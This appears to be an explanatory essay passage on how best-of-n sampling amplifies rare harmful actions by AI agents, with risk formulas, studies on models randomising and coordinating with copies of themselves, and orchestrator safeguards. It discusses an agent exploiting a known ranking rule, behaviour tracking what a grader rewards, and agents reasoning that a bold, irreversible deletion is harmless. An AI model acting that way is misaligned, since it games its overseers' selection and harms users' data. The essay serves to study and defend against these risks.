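The example of the folder of videos shows how much the best policy can depend on n. Suppose deleting a spare copy scores 1 and deleting the only copy scores −5. If the agent lists the folder whenever it judges it to be a spare, it scores 0.35 on average with a single call but −1.81 with best-of-50. Never listing the folder scores 0. The best policy for best-of-50 is to list the folder only about 3% of the times the agent judges it to be a spare, which scores 0.20. In effect, the batch then relies on one or two judgements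 instead of fifty.

An agent that doesn't know n, the number of calls per request, has to compromise between its possible values. If a tenth of requests use fifty calls and the rest use one, listing the folder after every favourable judgement scores 0.13 per request on average, which is better than listing it less often. If the penalty for deleting the only copy is 10 instead of 5, the same rule loses 0.21 per request. Uncertainty about n therefore calls for caution when the possible harm is large compared with the benefit, but not always.

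### How low the rate has to be

Let ε be the highest acceptable chance that a request ends in an excessive outcome. If an excessive plan always wins when there is one, a per-call rate p is safe when 1 − (1 − p)^n is at most ε. Solving for p gives

p ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/n),

which is close to ε/n when ε is small. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets this limit, a developer needs about 3/p test calls without a single lapse.

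| Calls per request | Highest safe rate per call for ε = 1% | Test calls needed, with no lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 300 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 50 | 0.020% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010% | 300,000 |

A program that retries without limit needs a different formula. Let q be the chance that a call writes an excessive plan that passes, and s the chance that it writes a modest plan that passes. The share of accepted plans that are excessive is then q/(q + s). To keep this share at or below ε, q must be at most εs/(1 − ε). If s and ε are both 1%, q can be at most about 0.01%. If no modest plan can pass, every accepted plan is excessive, however rarely the model writes one.

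No fixed positive per-call rate is safe for every number of calls. A rate of 0.02% keeps the risk of an excessive outcome at 1% over fifty calls, but the risk rises to 63% over 5,000. Averaging over requests can also hide a high risk for some of them. If a tenth of requests use fifty calls and the rest use one, a rate of 0.176% keeps the average risk at 1%, but the risk for the fifty-call requests is 8.4%.

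A model's restraint can hold across any realistic number of samples if the prompt alone decides the outcome, as when an agent practically never lists a file without confirming that it is disposable. That restraint may fail once a retry note or a rewording changes the prompt.

The drawback of such restraint is that the model can be wrong in every call. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete a folder that is safe to delete, and the agent wrongly refuses. If it refuses in 95% of calls, fifty calls have a 92.3% chance of producing at least one useful plan. Repeated sampling makes rare help likely, as it does rare harm. But if the prompt alone determines the answer, all fifty calls refuse, and retrying the same prompt will not help.

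One of these mistakes is easier to repair than the other, though. Fifty identical refusals are easy to notice, and the user can add a sentence to the prompt confirming that the folder is disposable, but nobody can restore deleted photographs without a backup. It therefore makes sense for a model to be rigid about actions that are hard to undo, and to let its outputs vary where a mistake does little harm, such as in the order in which it searches the disk.

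### Can models hold such policies?

Some of these policies require a model to do something a set fraction of the time, and current models are bad at this. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six recent models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability between 1/100 and 99/100, each time in a new conversation. When they could reason first, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier letter if the two probabilities differed. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies, when about 166 would have been correct.

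A disk-space agent with the same tendency would never list the videos when its policy was to list them 3% of the time. The user would lose little, and the result would reassure anyone who wants rare actions to stay rare. But a deliberate choice between two letters is very different from a lapse in a long plan. Even at a rate of 6 lapses in 960 calls, the 50 samples in a best-of-50 run would have a 27% chance of including at least one lapse. Without reasoning, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose a letter in 56% of its replies when it was supposed to choose that letter 1% of the time.

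Irrelevant details of the prompt also affected the choices. When both letters were supposed to be equally likely, Gemini chose the one named in the instruction 35% of the time if it was listed first and 67% if it was listed second. Restraint that depends on the prompt could change for similarly trivial reasons, so a developer should test it with several wordings and orders.

Giving the models a random number generator mostly solved the problem. All six then came within 3 percentage points of the stated probabilities on average, about as close as chance allows. They were less reliable when they had to work out the right probabilities themselves, in a game where players should randomise to avoid being predictable. Gemma 4 used the generator in 98% of decisions in a symmetric version of the game, but in only 7% in versions that raised one player's prize for one outcome. In the replies that Foster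 read, it calculated the right probabilities and then argued for a single choice. It made the driver's mistake of reasoning about one decision instead of choosing a policy for many.

A shared policy also requires a model to assume, in each call, that the other calls will probably do the same thing, and models differ in whether they reason this way. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each model was told how similar the other player was. As the similarity rose, up to 96% of the models' justifications used superrational reasoning, which means assuming that similar players will choose alike and picking the best option on that basis. Some models, however, treated the other player as independent and defected even at 100% similarity.

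Early evidence suggested that copies of a model coordinated poorly without communication. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then tested whether it could settle on the same answer as copies of itself. It scored 0, compared with −0.05 without this training, and they considered both results poor.

Models did better in a newer study, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), which gave more than twenty models questions where players win by choosing the same answer. The models often matched or outperformed people, and groups from the same family did better still because their answers varied less. The models did worse than people on one of the two main sets of questions, where the obvious answer often depended on culture.

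More reasoning didn't help, and sometimes made coordination worse. After long deliberation, one model often picked the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. That ruins coordination between players who see different orders, but candidates in a batch share a prompt, so they would all pick the same option. Fifty copies may therefore coordinate better than these results suggest, but the answer they agree on may still be unsafe.

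A model would also need to know its own lapse rate to tell whether it was below the limit. Binder and colleagues found that trained models could predict simple properties of their short answers, such as the second letter, better than other models could. The trained models failed with longer outputs, such as predicting whether a film review they would write would be positive, and a deletion plan is also a long output. Newer models may do better than these 2024 ones, but a developer who wants to know a lapse rate should still measure it by sampling.

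### Should the orchestrator tell the model?

An orchestrator could state in the prompt that it will draw fifty plans and carry out the one that frees the most space. The agent could then correct for selection. A 95% chance of being right about the videos wouldn't be enough, so it could look for a second copy before listing the folder for deletion. It could also report its doubts, for example by giving each file a probability of being disposable. This would help only if the selector used those probabilities, because a selector that counts only gigabytes would still prefer the plan with the largest and most doubtful files.

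The same notice also reveals what the selector rewards, so an agent that wants its plan to win knows to make it as large as possible. The experiments with o3 showed that a model's behaviour can follow its beliefs about what a grader rewards. Knowing about the other 49 plans could also make the agent less careful, if it reasons that a bold plan does no harm because a safer one will be available. That reasoning fails here because the selector favours the bold plan, though it would hold if the selector rejected bad plans.

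Telling the model what it did in earlier calls creates another problem. In one of Foster's experiments, models chose between two letters ten times in a row and could see their previous choices. When both letters were supposed to be equally likely, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the stated probability of one letter was 1/3, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. An agent that could see nine modest plans in its history might similarly treat a bold one as due. Foster didn't test this, and the frontier models mostly kept choosing the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal.

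A notice can also be false. If the program draws only one plan, an agent that believes it is one of fifty will be more cautious than necessary, which usually does little harm. It is much worse if the agent believes that a checker will discard unsafe plans when there is no checker. The agent should therefore let a notice make it more careful, but shouldn't rely on a promised checker when it plans an action it can't undo.

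The best notice seems to be one that gives the number of calls and the limits on what a plan may delete, but leaves out the ranking rule. The agent needs the number to judge how reliable each decision has to be. The ranking rule is less useful to it and is the easiest part to exploit. However, an agent that doesn't know the rule can't work out which of its mistakes selection will favour. No published experiment seems to have compared notices like these, but a developer could easily do so by giving the same task with and without each part.

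### Measures in the orchestrator

The orchestrator has access to n, the scores and all the other plans, which the model lacks, so its developer can often reduce the risk more reliably than the model can. The simplest measure is to cap n. If scores follow a bell curve, picking the best of ten plans still gives about two thirds of the gain over a single plan that picking the best of fifty would.

A second measure is to require every plan to meet a minimum standard before the program ranks it. The standard has to depend on something other than the score, such as whether each file has a backup. The table assumes that this check never rejects a modest plan, and that its chance of missing an excessive plan doesn't depend on whether it missed others.

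| Measure in the disk-space example | Excessive plan carried out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 with no check | 63.6% | None |
| Best-of-10 with no check | 18.3% | Less choice |
| Best-of-50, check catches 90%, winner only | 6.4% | No plan in 57% of runs |
| Best-of-50, check catches 90%, before ranking | 9.5% | Fifty checks |
| Best-of-10, check catches 90%, before ranking | 2.0% | Less choice, ten checks |
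| Best-of-50, check catches 99%, before ranking | 1.0% | Fifty checks by a better checker |

Checking every plan before ranking lets through more excessive plans than checking only the winner, because each plan checked is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. But the program nearly always has a plan to carry out.

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) tested a minimum standard for outputs on a small Gemma model that had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Most scoring models are trained on people's choices between two answers, so their scores rank answers but don't show whether the best one is acceptable. Rho and Lee trained a scoring model on simulated choices that included the option to reject both answers, so a score above zero means that an answer is acceptable.

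With ordinary best-of-n, the average quality of the winners rose with n, but false acceptances, which are bad winners that the scoring model rated acceptable, also rose, from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. Rho and Lee then drew samples in two batches of 16, stopping after the first batch if its best answer passed a threshold. A fixed threshold of zero led to 225 false acceptances, so a threshold alone didn't help. A threshold that rose with the number of samples reduced them to 63.

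They set the rising threshold with the same equation as the safe per-call rate. Suppose a single answer has a 5% chance of scoring above zero on hard prompts, where good answers are very rare. For the best of 32 answers to have the same 5% chance of passing, the threshold must be high enough that each answer passes only 1 − 0.95^(1/32) = 0.16% of the time.

This strictness also made the program reject about a third of the acceptable winners, as the share it accepted fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. That may be worthwhile when a mistake would delete someone's photographs, but not when it would only produce a dull film review. The experiment used one very small model and had another model judge tone in place of people, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents.

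The orchestrator can also keep the rejected candidates for review instead of discarding them. In the video example, about 47 of the fifty plans list the folder if it is a spare, and only two or three do if it is the only copy. The number of plans that list the folder is therefore an almost perfect test of whether it is a spare, but choosing the largest plan ignores that evidence. A program could delete a file only if at least half of the plans list it, or show the user any file that only a few plans list. This would sometimes block a good suggestion that appears in only one plan, and it wouldn't catch a mistake that appears in most of them.

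Stored candidates also provide a way to measure the lapse rate without extra calls. Testing whether a model meets the limit for best-of-50 takes 15,000 plans, or 300 batches of fifty. If the batches come from many different requests, the measured rate is an average, and the rate for some prompts may be much higher.
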